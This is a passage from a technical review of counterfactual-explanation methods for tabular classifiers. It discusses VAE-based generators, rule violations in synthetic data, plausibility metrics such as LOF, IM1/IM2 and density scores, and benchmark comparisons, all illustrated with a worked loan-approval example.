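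The same tables contain fractional counts. One client had one overdue payment, and REVISE recommended 1.7552. It also changed six months of high spending to 0.0547 months. These fractions appear because Joshi and colleagues modeled the counts as positive real numbers in their VAE. Using a distribution for counts, as C-CHVAE does, can remove this error.

Rounding afterwards is less reliable, because it can change the decision. In the loan example, the record (24, 7.4, 63, rent) scores exactly 10, and the classifier approves it. Rounding the years employed down to 7 lowers its score to 9.8, so the classifier refuses it.

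### Rule violations in synthetic tables

Tests on synthetic data give a better idea of how often generative models break rules. The researchers trained each model on a table, generated new rows and checked them against known rules. The rows were not counterfactual explanations, since the tests involved no classifier and no input that the rows had to stay close to.

In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) tested five models on six real datasets, each with 4 to 31 rules, all linear inequalities. In a dataset of medical records, for instance, a patient's highest haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest. One model, TVAE, is a variational autoencoder for tables. Three others are generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce rows that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The fifth, GOGGLE, learns a graph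 of the relationships between columns.

In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the test with the same models on five datasets and added rules with conditions. The table gives the percentage of generated rows that broke at least one rule.

| Dataset | TVAE, linear rules (2024) | Other four models (2024) | TVAE, with conditional rules (2025) | Other four models (2025) |
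|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 3.0 | 3.1–11.1 | 10.3 | 7.3–22.8 |
| LCLD (loans) | 3.9 | 6.1–100 | 10.3 | 7.1–70.4 |
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 55.5 | 41.6–57.0 | 44.9 | 52.7–80.6 |
| WiDS (medical) | 99.9 | 78.2–99.9 | not tested | not tested |
| FSP | 66.4 | 63.7–74.3 | not tested | not tested |
| News | 50.3 | 44.8–72.6 | not tested | not tested |
| CCS | not tested | not tested | 16.9 | 44.7–78.5 |
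| House (house prices) | not tested | not tested | 100 | 100 |

In both studies, more than half of the combinations of model and dataset had a violation rate above 50%. TVAE's rates ranged from 3% to 100%, so no single figure describes how realistic a VAE's output is.

A row adds the same amount to the violation rate whether it breaks one rule by a tiny amount or ten rules by a lot, and a longer list of rules gives a model more chances to fail. Some rules also exclude rows that are unusual but possible. For example, one rule for the house data requires a price above $400,000 in two particular postcodes, though a cheaper house could exist there.

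If the real records obey the linear rules, averaging cannot explain the violations, because an average of those records would obey the rules too. Errors in individual columns, or columns drawn too independently of one another, are more likely causes. It is also uncertain whether counterfactuals would break the rules about as often as random draws do. A search that starts from a real record's code and stays nearby might break fewer rules, but having to change the decision might lead it to break more.

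Both teams also built a way to prevent the violations. Stoian and colleagues added a final layer to each generative model that processes the columns in a fixed order. For each column, the layer calculates the highest and lowest values the rules allow, given the columns already processed, and moves any value outside these limits to the nearest permitted one. This design guarantees that the output follows the rules, and the violation rate was zero for every model and dataset.

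Linear limits cannot express a rule like the one about postcodes, which may permit two ranges separated by a forbidden gap. In the later study, the linear layer still left violations in 13% of TVAE's rows on the house data and in every row from one of the adversarial networks. Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer for conditional rules removed all of these violations.

Discarding bad rows worked less well. On the house data, it produced no acceptable rows even after 24 hours. In 17 of 20 comparisons on the other datasets, classifiers trained on the remaining rows had lower F1 scores (a common measure of accuracy) on real data than classifiers trained on the unfiltered output. Classifiers trained on rows generated with the new layer scored higher than those trained on the unfiltered output in 19 of 20. Removing impossible rows evidently does not ensure that the remaining rows represent the population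 well.

A counterfactual method would have to apply such a layer during its search. Suppose a VAE proposes (24, 13, 52, rent), which the classifier approves with a score of 11.7. Correcting the years employed afterwards to the permitted maximum of 8 lowers the score to 9.2, and the classifier refuses the applicant again. Since gradients can pass through both layers, a search like REVISE's could in principle include one and evaluate only corrected records.

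### TABCF and the treatment of categories

Newer autoencoders address some of the other weaknesses. In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) noted that existing methods rarely changed categorical features. On US census data, 94% of the features that one gradient-based method changed were numerical. REVISE and C-CHVAE also tended to change numerical features, particularly capital gains and losses.

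Panagiotou and colleagues attribute this bias to rounding. After each step of the search, the software rounds every category column to 0 or 1. If a step moves "rent" from 1 to 0.9 and "own" from 0 to 0.1, rounding restores the original values, and the search never gets from renting to owning. They traced this effect in the method with the 94% figure. Rounding is a less convincing explanation for C-CHVAE, which does not search by small gradient steps.

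Their own VAE turns each column into a vector and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn how the columns relate. For categorical columns, the decoder uses Gumbel-softmax, which gives the classifier a record with exactly one value per column but computes the gradient from a smooth version that can shift gradually between values. The search then lowers the sum of three terms, one for the classifier's decision, one for the distance between records and one for the distance between codes.

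Across five financial datasets, TABCF found a valid counterfactual for 99% of inputs on average. It changed 83% of the numerical features, compared with 85% to 100% for the other methods, and on the census data it changed numerical and categorical features about equally often. Panagiotou and colleagues did not measure plausibility, so these results show only that TABCF searches better and produces properly formed categories.

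During training, the weight of the divergence penalty is lowered from 0.001 to 0.00001, which makes reconstruction more accurate but the latent space less regular. This might make the counterfactuals less realistic, because a weaker penalty does less to close the gaps between codes, though the search term that keeps the new code near the old one should offer some protection.

### Clusters for each class

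*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) makes the search move away from the boundary. Its VAE has several Gaussian clusters for each class, five in the experiments, instead of a single Gaussian prior. It learns from the classifier's decisions rather than the recorded outcomes, so that each cluster represents a group of records that the classifier treats alike. Several clusters also let the model keep different groups separate instead of averaging them.

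To find counterfactuals, the algorithm, LAPACE, draws a straight line in latent space from the input's code z_x to the centre z_c of each cluster in the desired class:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_x + \tau\,z_c, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The method decodes points along each line to a cluster centre and runs the classifier on the decoded records. The user can choose the first record that changes the decision, the decoded cluster centre, or a record between the two. The centre gives the most typical result, but every applicant then receives the same few records, regardless of their situation.

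Jiang and colleagues compared LAPACE with methods based on real records, including a nearest-neighbour method and FACE, on four datasets with two classifiers each. They measured plausibility with the local outlier factor, which is high when a record lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. LAPACE had the best average score in all eight combinations of dataset and classifier. This result is direct evidence against the strong form of the claim about real values, at least when "realistic" means typical.

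The result makes sense because a cluster centre is typical almost by design. Plausibility improved from the earliest successful record to the centre, as expected from the argument about the decision boundary. But on the two purely numerical datasets, credit and wine quality, the scores were good along the whole path, so the lines apparently did not cross gaps where decoding is poor.

Jiang and colleagues also used those two datasets to test the methods with rules. They wrote 10 rules for the wine data and 18 for the credit data, each setting a range for one feature or requiring one feature to exceed another, and picked five at random for each input. LAPACE always found a record on its paths that satisfied all five and kept the desired decision. FACE has no built-in way to correct a finished record, so two adaptations of it built paths to its answers and then overwrote values to fit the rules.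 These succeeded for 74% to 100% of inputs.

Categorical features remained a problem for the VAE. Jiang and colleagues trained some classifiers on real rows and others on rows generated by their VAE, then tested both on real data. When all features were numerical, training on generated rows lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points on criminal justice data, where four of the seven features are categorical, and by about 13 points on the census data, where seven of the thirteen are. The researchers acknowledge that VAEs are less effective on datasets with many categorical features. Their decoder also rounds each 0-or-1 column separately, so this step doesn't ensure that exactly one housing column holds a 1.

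### Searching without the decoder

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, avoid decoder errors in the counterfactual by producing it without the decoder. They use the decoder in training to help shape the latent space, but their search changes the original record directly and can leave any chosen feature unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues use an encoder and decoder that approximate Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models of functions. Each has a layer of cosine functions with random, fixed weights, followed by a single layer that is adjusted in training. They argue that fewer adjustable weights make the model less likely to overfit. That would help with small datasets, but they did not test this by shrinking the training data. Their smallest training set had about 5,500 records.

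The method also estimates how densely the training codes fill the latent space. For a record x, it looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - \beta \log p\bigl(f_e(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \text{ lying on the decision boundary}$$

where f_e is the encoder, p the estimated density and β the weight given to density. The method thus places every counterfactual exactly where the classifier is undecided, and relies on the density term to find a well-populated part of the boundary. A large β crowds the counterfactuals together, so the researchers choose it by comparing their distribution with that of the real records projected onto the boundary.

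Zhang and colleagues tested their method on five datasets. They found that 99% of the counterfactuals were valid, and that the counterfactuals stayed close to their inputs. The classifier being explained was the model's own encoder with a linear layer on top, which made the task easier than explaining an unrelated system. The researchers measured realism by checking whether an autoencoder trained on the desired class rebuilt the counterfactuals better than one trained on the original class. Their method tied for the best realism score on the census data, but at least one competing method scored better on each of the other four datasets.

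They caution against relying on this score alone. On one loan dataset, a VAE-based method called CRUDS tied for the best score, 0.57, while their own method scored 0.85. But CRUDS had a diversity of only 0.02, against 0.41 for theirs, which means it gave nearly the same counterfactual to everyone.

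## How plausibility is measured on tabular data

Researchers measure a counterfactual's plausibility with proxies because, as Brughmans and colleagues point out, it can't be observed directly. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, lists several that compare the counterfactual with real records or with a model fitted to them. No proxy has become standard. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of all kinds and found no common protocol or agreement on metrics.

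The table below lists the most common measures of plausibility for tabular data. Its last column relates each measure to the three meanings of "plausible" (that a record exists, is typical, or is possible).

| Measure | What it computes | Better score | Sense of "plausible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-record distance | Distance to the closest real record | Lower; 0 for a copy | Exists |
| k-neighbour distance | Average distance to the k closest real records | Lower | Typical |
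| Local outlier factor | How much sparser the record's surroundings are than its neighbours' | About 1 or lower | Typical |
| Isolation forest | How many random splits it takes to separate the record from the rest | Higher; above 0 is normal | Typical |
| Reconstruction error | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the record | Lower | Typical, loosely |
| IM1 and IM2 | How autoencoders trained on different classes compare in rebuilding it | Lower | Typical of the desired class |
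| Log-density | Logarithm of the density a fitted model assigns to the record | Higher | Typical |
| Share above a threshold | Share of counterfactuals whose density exceeds a set value | Higher | Typical |
| Second classifier | Share of counterfactuals that another classifier also places in the desired class | Higher | None directly |
| Rule check | Share of counterfactuals that break a stated rule | Lower | Possible |

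### Distance to real records

Guidotti measures implausibility as the average distance from each counterfactual to the closest real record:

$$\mathrm{impl}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\;\min_{x\in X} d(x',x)$$

Here C is the set of counterfactuals, X the set of real records and d a distance.

In the loan example, suppose the bank uses NICE's distance but takes the ranges from a larger population, in which age spans 50 years, years employed spans 40 and income spans 100 thousand. The bank still has only two records, A (45, 24, 52, own) and B (23, 1, 28, rent).

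A generative model produces the record (38, 17, 47, own). This record obeys the employment rule, and the classifier approves it with a score of 13.2. Its distance to A is 7/50 + 7/40 + 5/100 = 0.365. The impossible record that NICE assembled, (24, 24, 30, rent), is closest to B, at a distance of 1/50 + 23/40 + 2/100 = 0.615. A copy of A would have a distance of 0.

A copied row therefore scores 0, the best possible score, by definition. A generated row, however sensible, can match that score only by reproducing a stored row. Using this measure presupposes that copied rows are more realistic than generated ones, so a comparison based on it cannot test whether they are.

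The measure also has trouble separating possible from impossible records among those that are not copies.

| Record | Obeys the employment rule? | Distance to nearest real record | Distance to A, the only approved record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A: (45, 24, 52, own) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Generated: (38, 17, 47, own) | yes | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| (24, 14, 30, rent) | no | 0.365 | 1.89 |
| (24, 24, 30, rent) | no | 0.615 | 1.64 |
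| (24, 2, 90, rent) | yes | 0.665 | 2.35 |

The 24-year-old who started work at ten scores the same as the sensible generated row, and both impossible records score better than the 24-year-old who earns 90 thousand. Guidotti acknowledges that the measure does not necessarily detect implausible combinations of values.

The ten-year-old employee scores well because the record is close to B, an applicant the bank refused. When neighbours of any class count, methods that barely change the input have an advantage, since the result stays near the people the input already resembled. Restricting the neighbours to the desired class, as in the last column, removes the tie, but it gives the advantage to methods that replace most of the record. The two impossible records also still score better than the high earner.

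Averaging over several neighbours weakens the advantage of copying. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses this version:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x')}\lVert x'-x_i\rVert$$

where N_k(x′) is the set of the k real records closest to x′. A copied row now contributes one distance of 0 out of k, and a copied outlier scores badly because its other neighbours are far away. In the bank's tiny table, with k = 2, the first four records above all score 1.13. Each of their values lies between those of A and B, so their distances to the two always add up to the same total. The measure no longer favours the copy, but it does not penalise the impossible records either.

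Rescaling the distances can make them useless for measuring plausibility. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) includes the k-neighbour distance in its search objective, but first subtracts the smallest of the k distances from each and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and distances of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 then both average 0.5, so a record far from all the data can score as well as one in the middle of it.

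Even a conventional choice of scale can change which record ranks as more plausible. If the bank scales by the ranges in its own two-row table (22, 23 and 24), the sensible generated row scores 0.83 and the ten-year-old employee scores 0.69, so the impossible record looks more plausible.

The distance also depends on how categories are treated. If the software stores "rent" and "own" as two 0-or-1 columns and adds up absolute differences, a housing mismatch adds 2 to the distance instead of 1. Guidotti averages the differences in the numerical and categorical columns separately, then adds the two averages, which gives the bank's single housing column as much weight as the three numerical columns together.

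The measure is less sensitive to any one error when a table has many columns. If the bank stored 20 more columns, and a typical new record differed from its nearest neighbour by 0.05 in each, these differences would add 1.0 to the distance, more than the 0.575 that the 24-year-old's impossible career adds.

### Local outlier factors

A fixed distance can mean different things in different places. Two wealthy customers may be far apart because few people are wealthy, and a new record halfway between them could still be an ordinary wealthy customer. The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing a record's density with that of its neighbours. *ARES* (2022), a paper on anomaly detection, sets out the calculation. It starts with the reachability distance from a record x to a neighbour o:

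$$\mathrm{reach}_k(x,o)=\max\{\,k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(x,o)\,\}$$

where k-distance(o) is the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The local reachability density of x is the inverse of its average reachability distance, and the LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of x:

$$\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)=\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\mathrm{reach}_k(x,o)\right)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\mathrm{lrd}_k(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}$$

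An LOF score near 1 means the record's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. *DCFO* (2025) reports that the original LOF paper suggested treating records with scores above 1.5 as outliers.

Copying a real record is less of an advantage under LOF than under the nearest-record distance. A copied outlier keeps a high score, and an exact copy gains little over a near copy because the reachability distance never falls below k-distance(o). Methods that aim for the centre of a group have an advantage, and LAPACE, which is one of them, did well on LOF. The weakness of LOF is that it only compares neighbours with each other. If a clerk's faulty template had produced a few dozen records of 24-year-olds with about 24 years of work, a new record among them would score close to 1.

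LOF can also fail numerically. In the main results of Wielopolski and colleagues, average scores on five of seven datasets are between 1.01 and 3.51. On the other two, Audit and HELOC, they range from 8 million to 409 million for every method that returned results except Keane and Smyth's, which scored 11.7 and 1.1. Wielopolski and colleagues note that almost all methods struggled on these two datasets but do not explain why.

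Repeated rows could produce numbers of this size. *Detecting Point Outliers Using Prune-based Outlier Factor (PLOF)* (2019) notes that the local reachability density becomes infinite when all reachability distances are 0, which can happen if the data contain duplicates of a record. Suppose a program avoids dividing by 0 by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the average distance. A row with more than k identical copies has a density of 10¹⁰. A counterfactual 0.1 away from these copies has a density of 10, so its LOF is a billion, although it is very close to real data. If this happened to one counterfactual in twenty, the average LOF would be about 50 million.

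The published figures are consistent with a few extreme values dominating the average. On Audit, the standard deviation across the five test splits is 2.2 times the mean for two of the methods, including Wielopolski and colleagues' own. One would expect this ratio if a single split produced nearly the whole total and the other four gave ordinary scores. But the paper reports neither the number of repeated rows nor the scores of individual counterfactuals, so duplicates are a likely but unconfirmed cause.

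If duplicates are the cause, the error favours methods that copy real records, because an exact copy of a repeated row has the same very high density as its neighbours and scores 1. A median, or the share of counterfactuals above 1.5, would be much less sensitive to a few extreme scores than an average. *CONFEX* (2025) reports only +1 for a record that is consistent with the data and −1 for one that is not. This keeps extreme values out of the average but also hides the difference between a slight outlier and a very implausible record.

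### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how easily a record can be separated from the others. It consists of many trees, each of which repeatedly picks a random column and splits the data at a random value, until the records are alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual records tend to end up alone after few splits. A common version of the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}-2^{-\bar h(x')/c(n)}$$

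where h̄(x′) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x′ and c(n) is the number expected for a sample of n records. Scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and Wielopolski and colleagues read those above 0 as normal.

The trees use no distances, so it does not matter whether the bank records income in pounds or thousands of pounds. Categories can still distort the result, because the trees are more likely to pick a column from a category that has many 0-or-1 columns.

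Each split uses a single column, so the method is best at finding extreme values. To isolate (24, 24, 30, rent) from ordinary customers, a tree must split on both age and years employed. In a table with dozens of columns, few trees will do so early. Methods that keep every value within its usual range therefore tend to score well, even if they combine ordinary values in impossible ways.

On the Audit data, counterfactuals from an older density-based method had an average isolation score of 0.10, which is comfortably normal and slightly better than the 0.08 for Wielopolski and colleagues' method. But the older method's average log-density was about −3,586, compared with 52 for the newer one. A few records with extremely low density may account for most of that average, but the two measures rank the methods' plausibility in opposite orders.

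### Autoencoders

The reconstruction error that NICE uses in its search can also serve as a measure:

$$\lVert x'-AE(x')\rVert^2$$

where AE(x′) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the counterfactual. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a denoising autoencoder, a type that learns to restore records after someone has added noise to them.

A low error means the record fits the patterns the network has learned, but such records may still be rare. Suppose an autoencoder for the bank's three numerical columns has learned to arrange customers along a straight line from B to A. It rebuilds the midpoint, (34, 12.5, 40), perfectly, even if the bank has no customers between the two groups. The measure may therefore favour the averaged records that a VAE can produce.

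Reconstruction error favours methods that minimise it. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge this bias towards the plausibility version of NICE and added other measures for that reason. Their experiments compared ten methods for explaining a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees). By reconstruction error, the plausibility version had an average rank of 2.88, about level with 2.91 for NICE's whole-row version. By distance to the five nearest neighbours, the whole-row version did clearly better, with an average rank of 1.77 against 2.54. It also did better on IM1 and IM2.

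Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM1 and IM2 in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019). Both measures use autoencoders trained on separate classes:

$$\mathrm{IM1}=\frac{\lVert x'-AE_t(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'-AE_o(x')\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad \mathrm{IM2}=\frac{\lVert AE_t(x')-AE(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

AE_t is trained only on the desired class, AE_o only on the original class, and AE on all classes. The small constant ε prevents division by 0. An IM1 below 1 means that AE_t reconstructs the record better than AE_o does. A low IM2 means that AE_t and AE produce similar reconstructions.

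Because IM1 is a ratio, an unrealistic record can score well. A record with errors of 2 and 10 has an IM1 of 0.2, which is better than the score of 1 for a record whose errors are both 0.1, although both networks rebuild the second record far more accurately. Methods that push a record away from its original class therefore tend to score better, whether or not the result is realistic.

IM2 depends on how the data is scaled, because it divides by the sum of the record's absolute values. Many programs standardise each column by subtracting its mean, so a record with the average value in every column becomes all zeros. Even a small difference between the autoencoders' reconstructions then gives that record a very large IM2.

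*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested both measures on images. It found that tiny, unrealistic changes could get good IM1 scores, that some classes may be easier to rebuild than others, and that differences in normalisation made scores incomparable between studies. On more complex images, neither measure clearly distinguished between the three methods tested. This last result may not apply to tables, which have far fewer columns than images have pixels, but the problems with normalisation and with differences between classes apply to any data.

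The two measures can also contradict each other. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) proposes a rival to Van Looveren and Klaise's method and shows two examples in which the older method's counterfactuals look less realistic than the new method's. IM2 was consistent with this judgement, but IM1 was much lower, and therefore better, for the records that looked less realistic.

### Densities under a fitted model

A more direct approach is to fit a model to the records of the desired class y′ and report log p(x′ | y′), the logarithm of the density the model assigns to the counterfactual x′. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets, uses a normalising flow for this. A flow learns a reversible transformation between the data and a simple distribution, so it can calculate a density for any record.

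A log-density means little on its own because it depends on the units. If the bank records an amount in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, every record's density falls by a factor of 1,000 and its log-density by 6.9. The order of the records stays the same, but scores from differently prepared data can't be compared. This affects the comparison in *PAR*. For its own method, *PAR* divides each feature into intervals and fits a separate density model to the intervals, while the competing methods are scored with a model of the raw features. A wide interval contains more probability than a narrow one, so part of any difference in score may come from the intervals.

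Flows also require continuous numbers, so Furman and colleagues convert categories into continuous values before fitting the flow. The density of a category therefore depends partly on this conversion.

In tables with many columns, the record with the highest density is not the most typical. Suppose a dataset has 23 independent columns, each following a standard normal distribution. A record with the average value in every column has a log-density 11.5 higher than the mean log-density of real records, yet almost no real records are close to average in all 23 columns. Ranking counterfactual methods by log-density therefore favours those that produce unusually average records.

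Wielopolski and colleagues avoid rewarding ever higher densities by reporting the share of counterfactuals that reach their median-based threshold, δ:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,p(x'\mid y')\ge\delta\,\bigr]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. About half of all real records in the desired class fall below δ, so this measure has the opposite bias to the nearest-record distance. A method that returned real approved applicants at random would score about 50%, while a generative method that avoided the less common half of the population could score 100%.

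Wielopolski and colleagues' own method produced counterfactuals that passed 99% or 100% of the time on all seven datasets. Keane and Smyth's method, which recombines real values, had a pass rate of 49% on law school data and 54% on HELOC. Real records would pass at about the same rate, so these two figures are not evidence that the method's counterfactuals were unrealistic. However, the law school figure varied widely between test splits, and on four other datasets only 10% to 37% of the counterfactuals passed, well below the rate for random real records.

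The perfect scores could result from how the search works rather than from realism. Wielopolski and colleagues' search raises the density of each counterfactual until it reaches δ, and they describe fitting only one flow for each combination of dataset and classifier. If that flow both guides the search and supplies the scores, a score of 100% shows that the search succeeded, but not that the flow describes the population correctly. The search would favor regions where the flow overestimates the density, and counterfactuals there would still score well.

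Furman and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem because it includes this method and scores all methods with the same type of flow. They justify the choice by citing Wielopolski and colleagues' finding that this type fitted the data best. That is a sensible reason, but a good fit on real records does not guarantee accuracy where an optimiser searches for high scores.

VAEs can also make the evaluation circular. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) defines plausibility as likelihood under the data distribution and includes a VAE's evidence lower bound in its search objective. A good score on the same bound would be weak evidence that the resulting counterfactuals are realistic, because the search already optimizes for it. An independent test needs a different kind of model, preferably one fitted to records that the generating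 model has not seen.

Scoring real records not used by any method would help with both biases. If real new customers typically lie 0.4 from their nearest neighbour in the bank's data, the generated row's distance of 0.365 is no reason to doubt it. If half of those customers fall below a density threshold, a method with a 50% pass rate does as well as real data.

### Second classifiers and explicit rules

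Another approach is to check whether a counterfactual remains valid under a different classifier g trained on the same data:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,g(x')=f(x')\,\bigr]$$

where f is the classifier being explained. Hvilshøj and colleagues call this the oracle score, and Brughmans and colleagues call it cross-model robustness. The reasoning is that classifiers agree where they have seen plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so an unrealistic record that exploits a quirk of one classifier should fail with another. Hvilshøj and colleagues admit that two classifiers may share the same weakness.

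The score depends heavily on how far a record lies beyond the decision boundary. Suppose the bank retrains its classifier so that each year of employment earns 0.45 points instead of 0.5. The record (24, 24, 30, rent) still passes easily with 13.8 points, although it is impossible, while the possible record (24, 8, 60, rent) drops from the passing threshold of 10 to 9.6 and fails.

The measure also favours copied training rows, since both classifiers learned from them. When Brughmans and colleagues explained a neural network and checked the results with a random forest, 94% of NICE's whole-row counterfactuals passed, compared with 86% of those from the What-If Tool. Both methods return real rows, but NICE uses only those that the model being explained classifies correctly, which probably explains the gap.

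Rule checks are the only common measure that tests directly whether a record is possible. The simplest version is the violation rate from the tests on synthetic tables, applied to counterfactuals:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,x' \text{ breaks at least one rule}\,\bigr]$$

Under the employment rule, (24, 24, 30, rent) fails, while the copy of A and the generated row both pass. The check requires no distance or fitted model and applies equally to copied and generated rows. It favours methods that enforce the same rules during their search, but if the rules are correct, the advantage here reflects a real property of the records.

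The result is only as good as the list of rules. Sanderson and colleagues let users fix features, set allowed ranges and specify that a feature such as age can only increase. Limits on single features would not catch the 24-year-old with 24 years of work experience. The rule that age can only increase concerns actionability, not plausibility.

A domain expert may notice errors that no rule covers. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) compared four algorithms on five datasets and concluded that numerical scores alone can mislead, especially for algorithms that ignore plausibility. They recommend also checking the counterfactuals against the data's context and expert knowledge.

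### Agreement between the measures

If these measures captured the same property, they would rank methods in much the same order. Brughmans and colleagues tested this for four of them, using ten methods, 40 datasets and two classifiers. They ranked the methods by each measure for each of 200 inputs per dataset and classifier, then calculated how strongly the ranks correlated. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

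| Pair of measures | Explaining a neural network | Explaining a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error and five-neighbour distance | 0.715 | 0.748 |
| IM2 and five-neighbour distance | 0.600 | 0.660 |
| IM1 and IM2 | 0.555 | 0.596 |
| Reconstruction error and IM2 | 0.527 | 0.587 |
| IM1 and five-neighbour distance | 0.497 | 0.523 |
| Reconstruction error and IM1 | 0.452 | 0.510 |

The plausibility measures agree moderately, while four ways of measuring proximity all correlated above 0.9, so the choice of formula matters much more for plausibility than for proximity. When the classifier was a neural network, the gradient-based method DiCE ranked last by five-neighbour distance but fourth by IM2.

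Even these correlations probably overstate the agreement. Brughmans and colleagues gave a method the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual, and five of the ten methods failed for more than a fifth of inputs on average. Each failure gets the worst rank on all four measures, which raises the correlations for a reason unrelated to plausibility. The comparison also leaves out LOF, isolation forests, fitted densities and rule checks, so it cannot show whether records that look typical are also possible.

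Two measures of plausibility may rank the same counterfactuals as better but differ on how much better they are. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a way to train classifiers so that their counterfactuals are more plausible, and reports two implausibility scores. On one credit dataset, this training reduced one score by about 10% and the other by about 25%.

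## Comparisons across many methods and datasets

The measures give conflicting results, so whether a comparison favours real records or generative models can depend on the choice of measures and methods. A full test of the strong claim would run whole-row, recombining and VAE-based methods on the same inputs and score them on several measures. Five large benchmarks published between 2021 and 2026 each cover part of this test.

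### Whole rows and recombined values on 40 datasets

Brughmans and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of methods that reuse real records. They took 40 datasets from a public collection, each with two classes and at least 500 records. The largest has 48,842 records, and the number of features ranges from 5 to 168. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each dataset, picked 200 inputs that neither classifier had seen, and used ten algorithms to explain each decision, for a total of 160,000 attempts. They ranked the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 for every input, then averaged the ranks. Average ranks that differ by more than 0.151 are significantly different.

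Six of the ten algorithms reuse real records: the four versions of NICE, the What-If Tool's search, and Keane and Smyth's method. SEDC works like the sparsity version of NICE but replaces values with the column's mean or most common category. CFproto, by Van Looveren and Klaise, steers its search towards a typical example of the desired class. GeCo uses a genetic algorithm, and DiCE optimises several counterfactuals together so that they differ from each other.

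The table shows the results for the neural network. All columns except coverage and the last one are average ranks, so lower is better. The last column is the share of counterfactuals that the random forest also placed in the desired class.

| Method | Coverage | Sparsity | Reconstruction error | Five-neighbour distance | Passed by second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, whole row | 100% | 5.17 | 3.10 | 1.92 | 94.3% |
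| What-If Tool (whole row) | 100% | 5.33 | 3.11 | 1.96 | 85.6% |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.27 | 2.76 | 81.3% |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 68.3% |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 1.67 | 4.15 | 3.92 | 68.7% |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 3.16 | 5.31 | 5.82 | 45.6% |
| CFproto | 76.7% | 5.35 | 5.86 | 6.02 | 43.5% |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 7.43 | 6.09 | 5.76 | 47.6% |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 3.67 | 6.61 | 6.92 | 54.9% |
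| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 4.39 | 6.66 | 6.45 | 43.4% |

In Brughmans and colleagues' comparison, the version of NICE that returns a whole training row ranked first or statistically tied for first on every plausibility measure, for both classifiers. Some of this advantage is automatic, because a copied training row is its own nearest neighbour and the autoencoder used to measure reconstruction error was trained on the same rows.

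The sparsity version has a better average rank for sparsity than the whole-row version (1.42 against 5.17), but a worse one for five-neighbour distance (3.86 against 1.92). The plausibility version ranks between them on both. In an example from the US census data, the classifier predicted an income below $50,000 for a 52-year-old divorced woman who worked 60 hours a week in sales and had no capital gains. The sparsity version changed only her capital gains, to $5,178. The plausibility version also made her two years older, which fits the data better if people with large gains tend to be older. The whole-row version used the record of a real 54-year-old, who also worked ten fewer hours a week.

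In this case the nearest real record differed from the input in only three features. More often, the nearest record is far from the input. When methods were ranked by distance to the input, NICE's whole-row version had an average rank of 5.37 for the neural network. It came behind SEDC, CFproto, DiCE and even Keane and Smyth's method, although all four were penalised whenever they found no counterfactual.

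SEDC and the sparsity version of NICE both make one replacement at a time and choose it by the same reward, so they differ mainly in where the new values come from. NICE takes them from a nearby record of the desired class, while SEDC uses column averages. NICE ranked better on every plausibility measure for both classifiers, and more of its counterfactuals passed the second classifier (68% against 46% for the neural network, 64% against 50% for the random forest). This favours real values over column averages, but it does not show how real values would compare with those from a generative model, which would take the person's other features into account.

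Keane and Smyth's method also uses only real values, yet it did badly. It had the worst average rank on reconstruction error for both classifiers, though its difference from DiCE was not significant for the neural network. On the other three ranked measures of plausibility, it came last, joint last or second to last. The contrast with NICE suggests that using real values matters less than how a method chooses and combines them. NICE copies values from the input's nearest unlike neighbour, whereas Keane and Smyth's method can copy them from records that are less similar to the input.

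### The effect of missing explanations

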